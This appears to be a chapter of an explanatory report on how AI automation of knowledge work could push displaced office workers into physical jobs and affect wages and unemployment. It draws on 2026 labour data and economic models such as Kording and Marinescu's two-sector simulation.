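In September 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market think tank, published an analysis that seems to contradict the fear that displaced knowledge workers will crowd out non-knowledge workers. Its chief economist, Gad Levanon, compared each group's unemployment rate with its own history since 2003. Unemployment among people aged 22 to 34 without a degree had rarely been lower, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima. For graduates of the same age, it had been higher only during the pandemic and the slow recovery from the 2007–09 recession.

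Occupations with more physical, in-person work tended to have lower unemployment relative to their own historical levels. Examples included construction, security, nursing and many restaurant jobs. Levanon attributes much of the change to labor supply. Skilled tradespeople are retiring, immigration has fallen and the number of Americans without a degree is shrinking, while the number of graduates keeps growing.

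Graduates are still less likely to be unemployed. In the year to July, the unemployment rate among people aged 25 to 54 averaged 2.7% for graduates and 4.7% for those with only a high-school diploma. Even among people who had not finished high school, the rate was 4.7% in August, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment rate for people with less than a high school diploma* (2026).

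The data are less encouraging for the youngest workers. The Economic Policy Institute (EPI) found that unemployment among people aged 22 to 27 without a degree rose from 5.9% in March 2024 to 7.1% in March 2026. Among graduates of that age, it rose from 4.0% in July 2023 to 5.3%. Both analyses can be right, because Levanon uses a wider age range and later data, and compares them with two decades that include a severe recession. But EPI's figures show little sign that young non-graduates are gaining from graduates' difficulties.

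The gap between the groups also began to narrow long before AI could do office work. In EPI's data, it fell from 4.1 percentage points at the end of 1979 to 1.8 points in March 2026. Researchers at the Cleveland Fed find that most of the recent narrowing comes from high-school graduates becoming more likely to find jobs (Conversable Economist, *Are the entry level jobs drying up for young adults*, 2025). They think the long slump after 2008 hid this trend.

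InContext's *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?* offers a less encouraging explanation: more young people without degrees have stopped looking for work and so no longer count as unemployed. Levanon's figures give this some support, since nearly a quarter of younger people with only a high-school diploma are outside the labour force, compared with about one in seven graduates.

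### Pay in 2026

Low unemployment doesn't necessarily mean good pay. Guastella (2026) points out in *What's the truth about the blue-collar job “boom”?* that more than a third of the jobs added in August were in low-wage sectors such as food service. Restaurants and bars alone added 59,000 of the 162,000 jobs added that month. The trades pay much better. Median annual pay in May 2024 was about $62,000 for electricians and $35,000 for home health and personal care aides, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

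In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026), two researchers at the investment firm Apollo, classified 321 occupations using records of how people use Anthropic's AI model Claude. They then compared pay before and after 2023. Real wages grew 6.7 percentage points less in the occupations that used AI most than in the others, but Edlich and Slok detected no effect on employment. They suggest that firms are holding down pay instead of dismissing people.

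The study's largest estimate, a 24.3% decline for service workers, applies only to service jobs with heavy AI use, not to waiters and carers in general. 凤凰网科技 notes that only 11 occupations in the whole study count as highly exposed, so the service figure must come from a handful of them at most.

Even the 6.7-point gap is hard to interpret. Ben Zipperer, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, points out that if AI makes software cheaper, firms may spend the savings on other kinds of workers and raise their pay. The gap would then partly measure those workers' gains. If displaced office workers instead crowded into the less exposed occupations and lowered pay there, the gap would shrink, and the study would understate AI's harm. The comparison cannot detect crowding because its benchmark is the workers who might be crowded out.

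Daron Acemoglu, whose task model appears earlier, sees no convincing evidence yet that AI has significantly changed wages in any industry or group. But he expects AI to reduce pay more than employment in the United States, because workers there change jobs easily and have a weak safety net.

### Why a strong market does not settle the question

Few displaced office workers seem to have moved into non-knowledge work so far. Berger (2026), in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, reports that new claims for unemployment benefits were below 200,000 a week for two straight weeks in September, and that layoffs were even lower than in the first half of the year. Carollo and colleagues also think that most of AI's effect on the labour market is still to come. A strong market for cooks in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of how cooks would fare if many displaced office workers entered their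 occupation.

A falling supply of workers could also hide an inflow that has already begun. Suppose retirements and lower immigration reduce the number of cooks by 4%, and former office workers fill the whole gap. Cooks' pay would stay the same, but without the newcomers it might have risen by 0.4% to 1.2%, using the range from the wage studies.

A weak market for non-knowledge work also would not prove that displaced knowledge workers had crowded into it. If restaurants closed because laid-off managers stopped eating out, cooks would lose pay even if no manager applied for a kitchen job.

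### Robots and driverless cars

All of this assumes that there will still be physical work for people to do. Levanon considers it an open question how much robotics will reduce blue-collar and service work.

Driving is the clearest case so far. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, gave about 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024. That is still far fewer than the 11 billion or so trips and deliveries Uber arranged worldwide in 2024. If Waymo's rides kept tripling every year, they would reach that number in 2031, though drivers in the cities where Waymo operates would notice the effect much sooner.

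Automation would add to the effects of crowding. Suppose former office workers increase the number of drivers by 10% and driverless cars take 10% of the work. If the elasticities of demand and supply sum to 2, drivers' pay would fall by about 10%, compared with 5% from the newcomers alone. Some existing drivers would then look for work in warehouses or kitchens, increasing competition there.

Lower pay would also slow the automation a little, because a driverless car is worth running only if it costs less than a human driver, and a lower-paid driver is harder to undercut.

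## Wage projections when AI automates knowledge work and workers move freely

When AI takes over office work, a cook may gain because customers have more to spend, but may also lose because former office workers compete for cooking jobs. Kording and Marinescu built a model that includes both effects and assumes anyone can move between office and physical work at no cost. In their main simulation, wages rise at first and then fall as AI takes over more of the office work.

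### Two sectors and one wage

The model divides the economy into a physical sector and an intelligence sector. A hospital, for example, needs people to examine patients and operate on them, and it also needs diagnoses and records. Each sector combines workers with its own kind of capital:

physical output: P = [α·K^ρ + (1 − α)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

intelligence output: I = [a^(1−r)·M^r + (1 − a)^(1−r)·N^r]^(θ/r)

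total output: Y = [τ·P^ρ + (1 − τ)·I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is physical capital, such as buildings and vehicles, and M is AI capital, roughly the amount of useful computing. L is the share of all workers in physical work and N is the share in intelligence work, so they add up to one. The variable a is the share of intelligence tasks that AI does. The weight α (alpha) sets the importance of capital within physical work, and τ (tau) sets the importance of physical work within the whole economy.

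The exponents determine how easily one input replaces another, because an exponent of ρ (rho) gives an elasticity of substitution of 1/(1 − ρ). Kording and Marinescu set ρ at −0.67, which gives the elasticity of 0.6 they took from manufacturing. They use this value between the two sectors and between workers and capital within physical work. For tasks within the intelligence sector, they use a higher elasticity of 2.2, taken from estimates for similar goods. The last parameter, θ (theta), is 0.94, so the output of intelligence work slightly less than doubles when both its inputs double.

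As AI takes over intelligence tasks, fewer are left for the workers in that sector. An extra office worker then adds less value than an extra cook, so office workers move into jobs like cooking until an extra worker adds the same value in either sector. Everyone then earns a wage equal to that value.

### When the wage falls

Because the two elasticities of 0.6 are equal, the wage depends on only two things that change:

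wage = τ·(1 − α)·(Y/L)^(1−ρ)

Y/L is the economy's total output divided by the number of physical workers. For small changes, this means:

change in wage (%) ≈ (1 − ρ) × (growth in output − growth in the physical share of employment)

When ρ is −0.67, the multiplier is 1.67. If automation raises output by 6% and the physical share by 3%, wages rise by about 5%. If the physical share rises by 9% instead, wages fall by about 5%.

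In this model, automation raises output whenever AI is abundant. Wages can therefore fall only if the physical share of employment rises faster than output. For this reason, Kording calls that share "your canary" in *Intelligence saturation*, a blog post about the model.

The employment share of less exposed occupations is useful mainly for ruling out a fall in wages. Kording and Marinescu note that, according to estimates by Hampole and colleagues, AI has if anything reduced the share of such occupations, including food preparation, because firms that don't use AI have grown less. In the model, automation can't be lowering wages while this share is falling. But a rising share would not show that wages were about to fall. In the main simulation, the share more than triples while wages are still rising, so anyone trying to anticipate a fall in wages would need to compare the share with output.

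### The main simulation

Kording and Marinescu hold both kinds of capital fixed and increase the share of intelligence tasks that AI does from zero to 100%. Marinescu told Penn Today that in this set-up "AI is not growing, but we have a ton of it". The table comes from solving the three equations with the paper's values (α = 0.7, τ = 0.2, K = 1.38 and M = 9). The units are arbitrary, so only the changes matter.

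| Intelligence tasks done by AI | Workers in physical work | Total output | Wage | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 0.75 | 0.65 | 86% |
| 2% | 30% | 1.39 | 0.77 | 55% |
| 14% | 47% | 2.33 | 0.85 | 37% |
| 30% | 60% | 2.96 | 0.87 | 29% |
| 40% | 66% | 3.25 | 0.86 | 27% |
| 60% | 76% | 3.71 | 0.84 | 23% |
| 80% | 87% | 4.07 | 0.79 | 19% |
| 100% | 100% | 4.36 | 0.70 | 16% |

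The wage peaks when AI does about 30% of intelligence tasks. The show notes to *Ioana Marinescu on insuring workers*, an episode of the podcast Justified Posteriors, give a similar turning point of roughly a third. From the peak to full automation, the wage falls by 20%, but it still ends 7% above its level with no automation.

As automation rises from zero to 40%, output grows to 4.3 times its initial level and the number of physical workers to 3.6 times, so output per physical worker rises by 19% and the wage by 33%. From 40% to full automation, output grows by only 34% while the number of physical workers grows by 53%, so output per physical worker falls. The early gains are large because automating the first few tasks puts a large stock of idle AI to work, while automating later tasks spreads the same stock over more of them.

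Readers of Kording's post objected that wages matter less than what they buy, and that AI will make many things cheaper. Wages in the model already account for this because they are in units of total output. A fall from 0.87 to 0.70 means that an hour's work buys 20% less of what the economy produces, on average.

Wages also do much better than workers' share of income, which falls throughout. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, a 2026 model of AI and an ageing population, similarly finds that, at plausible elasticities, more AI raises wages but lowers workers' share because output grows faster than pay. In Kording and Marinescu's simulation, 84% of output goes to the owners of AI and buildings at the end, but the model doesn't specify who they are.

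### Where the economy is on the curve

How much further wages can rise before they peak depends on how much intelligence work machines already do. Kording and Marinescu suggest a rough figure of 14% by 2018, because routine jobs fell from 49% of cognitive jobs in 1976–1989 to about 35% in 2018. They assume, for the sake of argument, that computers caused the entire fall. Starting from 14%, wages rise only another 2% before peaking and end up 18% lower than today.

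The other columns of the table suggest an earlier starting point. When AI does 14% of intelligence tasks, 47% of people in the simulation do physical work, but Kording and Marinescu based the amount of physical capital on a share of 30%. Workers also receive only 37% of output, compared with 53% in American business in 2026. The simulation comes close to both the 30% and the 53% when AI does just 2% of intelligence tasks. From that point, wages can rise by at most 13%, and full automation leaves them 9% lower than today.

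Neither starting point is clearly right. A physical share of 47% is fairly close to the 44% of Americans in manual occupations, which is a better count of physical workers than 30%. One row therefore fits the labour market, while another fits the division of income. Because the economy's current position is so uncertain, a turning point at "a third of tasks" is little help in predicting when wages might fall.

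### What the newcomers cost the people already there

The wage path combines the benefit of AI with the harm from new entrants, so it doesn't measure crowding on its own. Running the same equations without movement between the sectors separates the two effects.

Suppose AI's share of intelligence tasks rises from 14% to 40%. If nobody could change sector, physical workers' wages would rise from 0.85 to 1.43, a gain of 68%, because AI would make their work much more valuable. Intelligence workers' wages would fall to 0.63. If workers could move freely, everyone would earn 0.86. Intelligence workers moving into physical work would therefore remove almost all of the physical workers' gain, although physical workers' pay would never fall.

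A cook in this economy would earn about 1% more than before AI, but 40% less than she could have earned without crowding from displaced knowledge workers. She might reasonably say that AI had done nothing for her wages, and a study comparing her pay before and after would find no sign of harm.

That 40% is probably much too high, because wages in the model respond very strongly to new entrants. When the two sectors pay the same, moving a few people between them leaves total output almost unchanged. The wage equation then implies that a 1% increase in the physical workforce lowers those workers' pay by 1.67%. The immigration studies described earlier mostly found a fall of 0.1% to 0.3% for the same increase.

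In the example, the physical workforce grows by 38%. At the rates found in those studies, this would lower pay by 4% to 12%, and physical workers would keep most of their gain, although the higher pay would attract still more people. The model's result differs mostly because it assumes that workers can't work less when pay falls and that employers never add kitchens or vans for the newcomers to use. Marinescu compares the result to adding more and more drivers for the same number of cars.

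The studies may understate the effect of a nationwide shock, so the true figure could be closer to the model's. But the full 1.67% would be justified only if automation happened very suddenly, because over several years restaurants can buy more ovens.

### Changing the assumptions

Kording and Marinescu varied their assumptions one at a time. The figures in the next table again come from solving their equations.

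| Assumption | Wage with no automation | Highest wage | Wage at full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main simulation | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Twice as much physical capital | 0.71 | 1.10 | 0.94 |
| Sectors harder to substitute (elasticity 0.5) | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Sectors easier to substitute (elasticity 0.9) | 0.67 | 1.03 | 0.43 |
| Physical work has more weight (τ = 0.35) | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

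Doubling physical capital raises wages most after a great deal of automation, when most people do physical work. Wages still fall after their peak, but they never go back below 0.87, the highest wage in the main simulation. Kording and Marinescu therefore suggest subsidising investment in places where people work in person, such as hotels and building sites. They also see a case for slowing automation to allow time for this investment, although that means less output in the meantime.

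The elasticity of substitution between the sectors matters most. At 0.9, wages rise by more than half and then fall almost 60% from their peak, but at 0.5 they hardly fall. A higher elasticity means customers more readily accept on-screen entertainment in place of a restaurant meal, so cheap AI draws more spending away from cooks just as more people look for work as cooks.

Kording writes that this elasticity can be measured and that nobody is measuring it. The podcast gives a reason to doubt the value of 0.6. If the two sectors were complements, the share of income going to intelligence should have fallen as it got cheaper, yet that share seems to have risen. The rise could have other causes, such as software companies with little competition charging high prices. But if the true elasticity is closer to one, workers' wages fall more than in the main simulation.

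### When the amount of AI keeps growing

Holding AI fixed makes the simulation easier to understand, but it is an odd assumption when the price of AI, by Kording and Marinescu's own account, halves about every six months. They therefore ran a second set of simulations in which AI takes over all intelligence tasks within five years, the stock of AI keeps growing, and physical capital stays the same.

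If AI capital doubles every 24 months, wages rise throughout the five years instead of rising and then falling. With the same starting stock as before, the wage in the equations is about 2.1 at full automation, three times the 0.70 in the main simulation. If AI capital doubles every six months, the wage reaches about 4.6 and then levels off, because more AI cannot raise it above about 4.8. By then more AI adds little to output, and only more buildings, equipment or workers would increase it much.

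Wages also fall if the stock of AI doubles every 24 months and the sectors are substitutes, with an elasticity of 1.33. They roughly double by the middle of the five years, then drop to about 0.8 times their starting level by the end. After that they grow again without limit, because AI can replace the scarce physical output.

This weakens the case for expecting a fall in wages more than any of the changes in the table. The model produces a lasting fall before full automation only if AI takes over tasks much faster than the stock of AI grows, or if customers readily accept AI services in place of physical ones. The first condition could hold for a year or two if a new AI system could suddenly do many jobs but there were too few chips to run it. But companies would then automate only the tasks where AI saved the most money, which would slow the movement of workers into physical work.

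The projected wage gains are no more reliable than the projected losses. A sevenfold rise in real wages within five years would be far outside historical experience. That projection depends on the assumption that companies can use every additional unit of AI productively at once, without reorganising, getting permits or training anyone.

### Why the hump is an illustration

Kording and Marinescu chose three important values rather than estimating them. Their parameter table explains that they set α and τ to illustrate a hump-shaped wage path, and they set the amount of AI high enough to make it abundant. The main simulation therefore isn't evidence that wages will rise and then fall. Raising τ from 0.20 to 0.35, a no less plausible value, makes wages rise all the way to full automation.

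The sensitivity tests are better evidence because the hump also appears under many other parameter values. They also show what would have to be true for wages to fall. Kording writes in his post that the hump "isn't a prediction" because it depends on unknown parameters.

For the crowding question, assuming a single wage is a greater limitation than the choice of weights. Office workers and cooks earn the same before AI arrives, so office workers start moving as soon as AI automates its first task. In reality, the average manual job pays just over half as much as the average non-manual one. An office worker who still has a job would have no financial reason to move until her pay had fallen by almost half. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, a 2026 model of tax policy, cognitive workers start to prefer manual jobs once AI reaches a certain threshold. From that point, the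 best policy in that model is to tax AI capital and subsidise manual labour.

Much of the early movement of workers in Kording and Marinescu's table would therefore probably not happen. In a real economy, office pay might fall for a long time while cooks gained from cheaper intelligence and faced few new competitors. People who lost their jobs outright would still move sooner, because they could no longer earn their old pay.

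The single wage also doesn't show which workers lose income. When everyone earns 0.70 at full automation, a former lawyer and a lifelong cook have the same pay, but the lawyer may have lost three-quarters of her income and the cook none. The average wage could rise even as lawyers take large losses, or fall even as cooks gain.

### Displaced experts who stay in knowledge work

In Kording and Marinescu's model, displaced office workers can move to only one other kind of work. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, instead study movement within knowledge work. In their model, "workers" handle ordinary cases, such as customers' questions, and pass the ones they can't solve to more knowledgeable "solvers". A law firm with junior lawyers and partners works roughly like this.

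The effect of AI depends on its level of knowledge. An AI agent about as knowledgeable as a junior lawyer takes over ordinary cases and pushes some junior lawyers up into solving harder ones. An agent as knowledgeable as a partner pushes the least expert partners down into ordinary cases. These displaced knowledge workers then compete with people below them, so this should be a clear example of crowding.

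Yet the least knowledgeable workers gain, because they can now get expert help cheaply. Suppose the AI can solve 90% of cases, a worker spends one day on each case, and each request for help uses a fifth of a day of the AI's time. If computing power is plentiful, some AI agents will work alone, so renting an agent for a day costs what it could produce by itself, 0.9 cases. A worker who can solve 30% of cases needs help with the other 70%, which costs 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.9, or about 0.13 cases a day. With help she solves 90%, so she earns about 0.77 cases a day after paying for the help, instead of the 0.30 she could earn alone.

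A former solver who can handle 80% of cases without help needs much less of the AI's time and earns about 0.86. She knows far more than the first worker but earns only 12% more. Her loss comes mostly from the AI making her expertise common. Her arrival doesn't reduce the first worker's pay.

Ide and Talamàs get that last result by assuming that there are always more cases than people and AI agents can handle, and that each solved case is worth the same however many others are solved. Newcomers therefore can't create unemployment or push down prices, though they could in a call centre with a fixed number of calls. The gains for the least knowledgeable also depend on AI being as good as the solvers, since AI that knows only as much as ordinary workers competes with them directly and lowers their pay.

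Their model is still a useful correction to one with only two sectors, because some displaced experts may take less demanding office jobs and never compete with cooks or drivers. But this requires employers to want a person to handle cases that the AI could handle alone, and fewer employers will want that if human workers cost more than computing power.

### When machines can do physical work too

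Displaced knowledge workers can move into physical jobs only as long as machines can't do those jobs. One reader of Kording's post argued that robots are held back mainly by their intelligence, so very capable AI would soon automate physical work too. Kording and Marinescu reply in their paper that the model would still apply if the sectors were relabelled as work that machines can do and work that they can't. But the second sector would then be smaller, and more displaced workers would have to move into it.

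Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank all tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them, instead of dividing them into knowledge and non-knowledge work. Adding numbers ranks near the bottom, while walking over uneven ground ranks high even though people find it easy. Over time, machines become able to do tasks higher in the ranking. The tasks are complements, so the economy always needs some of each.

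Here too, wages rise and then fall if the amount of capital stays fixed. At first, automation frees people for the tasks that only people can do, which makes everyone more productive. Once the share of tasks that machines can do exceeds K/(K + L), where K is capital and L is labour, there are more than enough people for the remaining tasks. With ten units of capital for each worker, this threshold is 91%. Beyond it, some people have to do tasks that machines can also do, and everyone's wage falls to what it costs to have a machine do the same work.

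If capital grows, wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, wages grow fastest in the long run when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Above 18% a year, investment can't keep up with automation and wages collapse. In the simulations, they fall from about 1.4 to 0.5, a loss of nearly two-thirds.

One of the four scenarios Korinek and Suh simulate closely resembles the displacement of office workers. A burst of automation, perhaps of cognitive jobs, removes a large share of tasks within a few years, but many harder tasks remain for people. Wages collapse because everyone crowds into the remaining tasks. Companies then build up enough capital to make labor scarce again, and wages start to recover around the ninth year. Crowding is therefore temporary in this case, much as it seems to have been in Israel,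 but it lasts long enough that it can ruin a worker's career.

In two of the other scenarios, every task is automated within 5 or 20 years, and wages collapse before automation is complete. Later investment can't reverse the collapse, because new machines can do anything a person can. Korinek and Suh add that faster technological progress could still raise wages afterward, and that society might reserve some jobs, such as judge or priest, for people. A shortage of land or minerals would make the outcome for wages worse by limiting how far investment could keep up with automation.

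Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, puts more weight on such shortages. If AI can replace people in all work and can multiply faster than factories or farmland, each extra unit of labour, human or artificial, adds less output than the one before. Barnett guesses there is a one-in-three chance that wages will fall below what a person needs to survive within 20 years, but also thinks rapid innovation could keep them high for many years. These are one writer's guesses, but the mechanism is the same one that lowers cooks' pay in Kording and Marinescu's model, with AI as the added labour.

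These wage falls all depend on displaced people being able to do the work that remains. Korinek and Suh also consider workers who differ in the most complex task they can do. Once machines reach a worker's limit, she can't move up to harder tasks, so she earns no more than a machine would cost for the same work. People who can do harder tasks face no extra competition, and their wages may keep rising as their numbers shrink. If former accountants could not learn to wire houses, electricians' wages might rise in this way, and the accountants would bear the whole loss.

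## How switching costs change wage and unemployment projections

If a displaced accountant can start work as a carer tomorrow, other carers share part of her loss because the extra competition lowers their pay a little. If the move takes her two years, their pay holds up for longer, but she earns nothing in the meantime. Kording and Marinescu's projections allow only immediate moves, so they include no unemployment. With switching costs, carers' pay falls more slowly, but displaced workers may be stuck without a job or with much lower pay.

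### An example with 100 workers

Suppose 60 of 100 workers do knowledge work, the other 40 do non-knowledge work, and AI eliminates six knowledge jobs. Suppose also that each 1% rise in the supply of non-knowledge labour lowers non-knowledge wages by 0.3%, the top of the range from the wage studies. The table shows what happens if all six displaced workers move to non-knowledge work at once, if a third of those still jobless move each year, and if none move.

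| What the six displaced workers do | Fall in non-knowledge wages | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| All move at once | 4.5% | 0% |
| A third of the jobless move each year: year 1 | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Year 2 | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Year 3 | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| None move | 0% | 6.0% |

When all six move, 46 people do the work that 40 did before, so supply rises by 15%, and 15 times 0.3% is 4.5%. In the gradual case, two people move in the first year, which raises supply by 5%.

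Over three years, gradual movement saves each of the 40 incumbents about three weeks' pay compared with immediate movement, but it costs each displaced worker an average of 1.3 years' pay at the non-knowledge wage. In total, the displaced workers lose about three times as much as the incumbents save. Employers or customers also gain part of what the incumbents lose, because they pay less for cooking and care, but nobody gains from the work that jobless people don't do.

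Gradual movement gives demand time to grow, an advantage the table leaves out. If demand for non-knowledge work grew by 3% a year, wages would be 3.6% lower in the first year after an immediate move, but never more than 0.7% lower if workers moved gradually.

The zero in the table's first row is optimistic because it requires employers to hire 15% more people after a pay cut of only 4.5%. In the German border towns, employers' demand responded much less to wages. If demand responded that weakly here and no incumbents left, pay would have to fall by roughly a quarter for all six to find work. If cooks and carers left work as readily as the Germans did, pay would fall less but fewer cooks and carers would have jobs, even though the former office workers had moved easily.

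### When pay cannot fall

When a minimum wage or fixed pay scale keeps wages from falling, crowding causes unemployment instead of lower pay. Suppose all six displaced workers are ready to move, but non-knowledge pay cannot fall. Employers have no reason to hire more than 40 people at the old wage, so 46 people compete for 40 jobs and six end up unemployed. Six people are also unemployed when nobody moves, but here some of them may be workers who already did non-knowledge work.

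Who ends up unemployed depends on whom employers prefer. Suppose ten of the 40 jobs come open during the year and the ten people who held them want similar work. With the former office workers, there are now 16 applicants for ten jobs:

| How employers choose | Former office workers without a job | Incumbents without a job |
|---|---|---|
| They prefer experience in the occupation | 6 | 0 |
| They choose at random | 2.25 | 3.75 |
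| They prefer former office workers | 0 | 6 |

If a wage floor stops pay from falling by more than 1.5%, employers hire 42 people, four remain unemployed and everyone in non-knowledge work takes a 1.5% pay cut.

Retraining raises total employment less when a wage floor binds. It can help a former analyst get a care job, but if the number of care jobs is fixed, someone else doesn't get that job. Retraining adds to total employment only if employers had vacancies they could not fill or if demand is growing.

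### How the speed of automation matters

AI could eliminate the six jobs over ten years or over two. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Fast to Adjust*, models economies that end up with the same amount of automation but reach it at different speeds. Displaced workers retrain for work that machines can't do, and some of them give up and leave the labour force for good:

yearly change in the number retraining = newly displaced workers − (ρ + μ) × number retraining

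Here ρ (rho) is the yearly rate at which people finish retraining and find work, and μ (mu) is the rate at which they give up. Automation starts slowly, speeds up and then slows as it nears its limit. Doubling its speed doubles the most workers displaced in any year but doesn't change the total.

In the 100-worker example, with ρ set at a third and nobody giving up, the equation gives a peak unemployment rate of 1.8% if automation takes about nine years to go from 10% to 90% complete. The peak rises to 2.7% if this takes a little over four years, and to 3.6% if it takes just over two.

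In the full model, more displaced workers give up looking for work when the queue for retraining is long or when the work they are training for pays poorly. Faster automation lowers the pay of people already doing that work more during the transition, because newcomers arrive sooner. In the long run, it leaves their pay higher than slower automation would, because more displaced workers have given up. Higher wages for carers are therefore not enough to show that the transition went well.

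Levy Yeyati concludes that firms automate faster than is best for society, because no firm accounts for how its layoffs lengthen the queue for everyone else. Better retraining raises the best speed of automation, so the model implies expanding retraining first and then allowing automation to speed up.

The wage losses in the baseline model are probably too large, because it leaves out the extra demand that comes from higher output. But the model may understate the harm from long queues for retraining, because the number of people who finish each year rises in proportion to the number waiting, as if colleges could always add places. With a fixed number of places, as on many Danish degree courses, a sudden wave of layoffs would leave people waiting much longer.

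### AI that opens office jobs to more people

In the scenarios so far, people move only out of knowledge work. But AI could also make office jobs easier and draw people into them from cleaning or catering. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) presents a model in which workers can move in either direction, estimated from the careers of Americans surveyed since 1979.

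Workers in the model differ in five kinds of skill: manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal. There are 93 groups of occupations, each made up of tasks that require these skills at levels from 1 to 7. Every year from age 25 to 64, a worker chooses the occupation with the highest value of

log(wage) + pleasantness of the occupation − switching cost + β × value of her future career

In the model, wages include a random part that varies by occupation and year. Workers learn by doing tasks that are somewhat too hard for them, so a job that pays less now can be worth taking if it teaches them more. The discount factor β is only 0.78, so workers value a payoff next year at 78% of the same payoff this year.

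Althoff and Reichardt estimate that changing occupation costs as much as losing 29% of a year's pay. This is far below most of the estimates described earlier, which ranged from about one to 13 years' pay. The estimates are hard to compare directly because, if people care little about the future, a small cost is enough to explain why they don't move to better-paid work. Althoff and Reichardt's model also counts skill separately, so a lawyer who becomes a mechanic bears the 29% switching cost and then earns less because she has little skill at repairing cars.

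An underqualified worker loses little productivity when the skill gap is small and much more when it is large. A worker who is one point short of a task's requirement in one skill is 4.3% less productive at it than if she met the requirement. The same formula gives a loss of 16% at two points and 33% at three.

AI changes the model in three ways:

- **Augmentation** makes everyone faster at a task.
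- **Automation** hands the task to a machine.
- **Simplification** lowers the skill the task requires.

If AI lowers a requirement by one point, someone who was three points short becomes 25% more productive at the task, while someone already fully qualified gains nothing.

Althoff and Reichardt asked several language models how much AI could augment, automate or simplify each of about 19,500 tasks if progress were slow, moderate or rapid. In the moderate scenario, AI can do 22% of tasks alone and saves workers about a quarter of their time on average, and average wages rise by 28%. Inequality, measured as the wage that a tenth of workers exceed divided by the wage that a tenth fall below (the 90–10 ratio), falls by 13% with slow progress, 24% with moderate and 33% with rapid.

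Inequality falls because low-paid workers gain a lot, while the highest-paid gain almost nothing. Simplification causes this pattern. Without it, wages would still rise, but inequality would increase slightly. On its own, simplification lowers average wages by about 3%, because people learn less from doing easier tasks.

### Where the crowding happens in this model

Simplification causes crowding in knowledge work. Among broad occupational groups, the sciences and the architecture and engineering group have the largest gains in employment share and the largest falls in average pay. More people can now do these jobs, and the newcomers are less skilled than existing workers, which lowers average pay even if no individual takes a pay cut.

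In building cleaning and maintenance, by contrast, average pay rises more than in any other group while employment falls. Some people who would have been cleaners can now get better jobs, so employers have to pay more to attract the rest, which is nearly the reverse of CitriniResearch's story.

In the model, AI displaces some office workers. Total pay falls in office support and in business and finance, and some detailed occupations lose more than half their workers. Total pay in construction rises by about 50%. Wages at the bottom still rise despite the movement out of clerical work, because AI also makes other knowledge jobs easier to enter.

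This should reassure a cook only if employers will still want people in the simplified jobs. A cook may be able to become an engineer if AI lets a less-skilled person do an engineer's work, but if AI does that work alone, neither the cook nor the engineer gets the job. People still do most of the work even in the rapid scenario, in which AI does 37% of tasks alone. However, two of the language models that rated the tasks, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, date from 2024 and are much less capable than those of late 2026, so their ratings may be poor predictions of what AI will be able to do. Althoff and Reichardt acknowledge that their range of scenarios may shift as AI develops.

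There is some evidence that simplification has begun. Althoff and Reichardt counted specialised words in American job advertisements to measure the expertise employers asked for. In occupations where they predicted more simplification, this measure began to fall after 2022, with no unusual trend before. However, advertisements show only what employers ask for, and employers hiring fewer engineers might also write their advertisements differently. Employers also seem to be hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs, which we would not expect if those jobs were opening up to many more people.

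The wage gains also depend on the cost of adopting AI. When Althoff and Reichardt include this cost, which they put at about a quarter of a worker's output, the average wage gain in the moderate scenario shrinks from 28% to 0.3%. Inequality still falls by 15%. They estimated the cost from data on AI use in 2024, and it has probably fallen since.

The model has no unemployment, so it cannot show displaced workers crowding others out of jobs, or an analyst spending two years looking for work. It also assumes the same switching cost for every move, whether or not the new occupation requires a licence. It predicts moves between 22 broad groups of occupations fairly well, with a correlation of 0.56 between predicted and actual patterns. For detailed occupations the correlation is only 0.20, so the model is a weak guide to whether former clerks would become drivers or carers.

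### Transitions that take a generation

If AI raises demand for electricians, laid-off office workers could retrain, or the occupation could grow mainly because more young people choose it. To find out when each kind of adjustment happens, Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024) compared two earlier changes in the United States in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, using census data on men's jobs and pay.

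After 1900, electricity and assembly lines raised demand for manufacturing work. Employment in the occupations that benefited grew quickly, and older and younger workers moved into them to a similar extent. After 1980, information technology raised demand for occupations such as managers and scientists. Their relative pay rose quickly, but their share of employment hardly grew for 20 years, and the growth that followed came entirely from younger workers.

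Adão and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how specific the skills were. Factory work in 1900 was fairly similar to other work, while the jobs that benefited from computers in 1980 were less so. They can reproduce both transitions in their model by changing only how easily existing workers can move between jobs. The periods also differed in other ways, including the world wars and the Depression, so skill specificity may not explain everything.

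This suggests that the effect on existing workers will depend on their occupation. Pay would fall early in driving and food delivery, which office workers can enter quickly. If demand for electrical work rises, electricians could earn more for many years while the number of young electricians slowly grows, but a fifty-year-old analyst would gain little from this.

When workers move slowly between jobs, everyone else loses too, because the benefits of the technology arrive later. Adão and colleagues calculate that the welfare loss from the slow transition would have been a third smaller if older workers could have moved fairly easily into jobs that used information technology.

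These results raise doubts about retraining older workers for very different jobs. *Technological Transitions with Skill Heterogeneity Across Generations*, an earlier version of the research, found that recent innovations favouring cognitive work led many young people to train but had little effect on older workers. Older workers might do better with shorter courses that build on their existing skills, such as one that prepares an accountant to run a building firm's office. But this evidence reflects the help available at the time, and better-funded training might have changed what people did.

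### Workers who cannot afford to wait

Displaced workers may be unable to afford retraining even when it would raise their lifetime earnings. An accountant might know she would earn more as a nurse in three years, but she has to pay her rent until then. If she can't borrow against her future pay, she may take a driving job instead. Limited savings could therefore increase crowding in the occupations that are easiest to enter, even when better-paid ones are short of staff.

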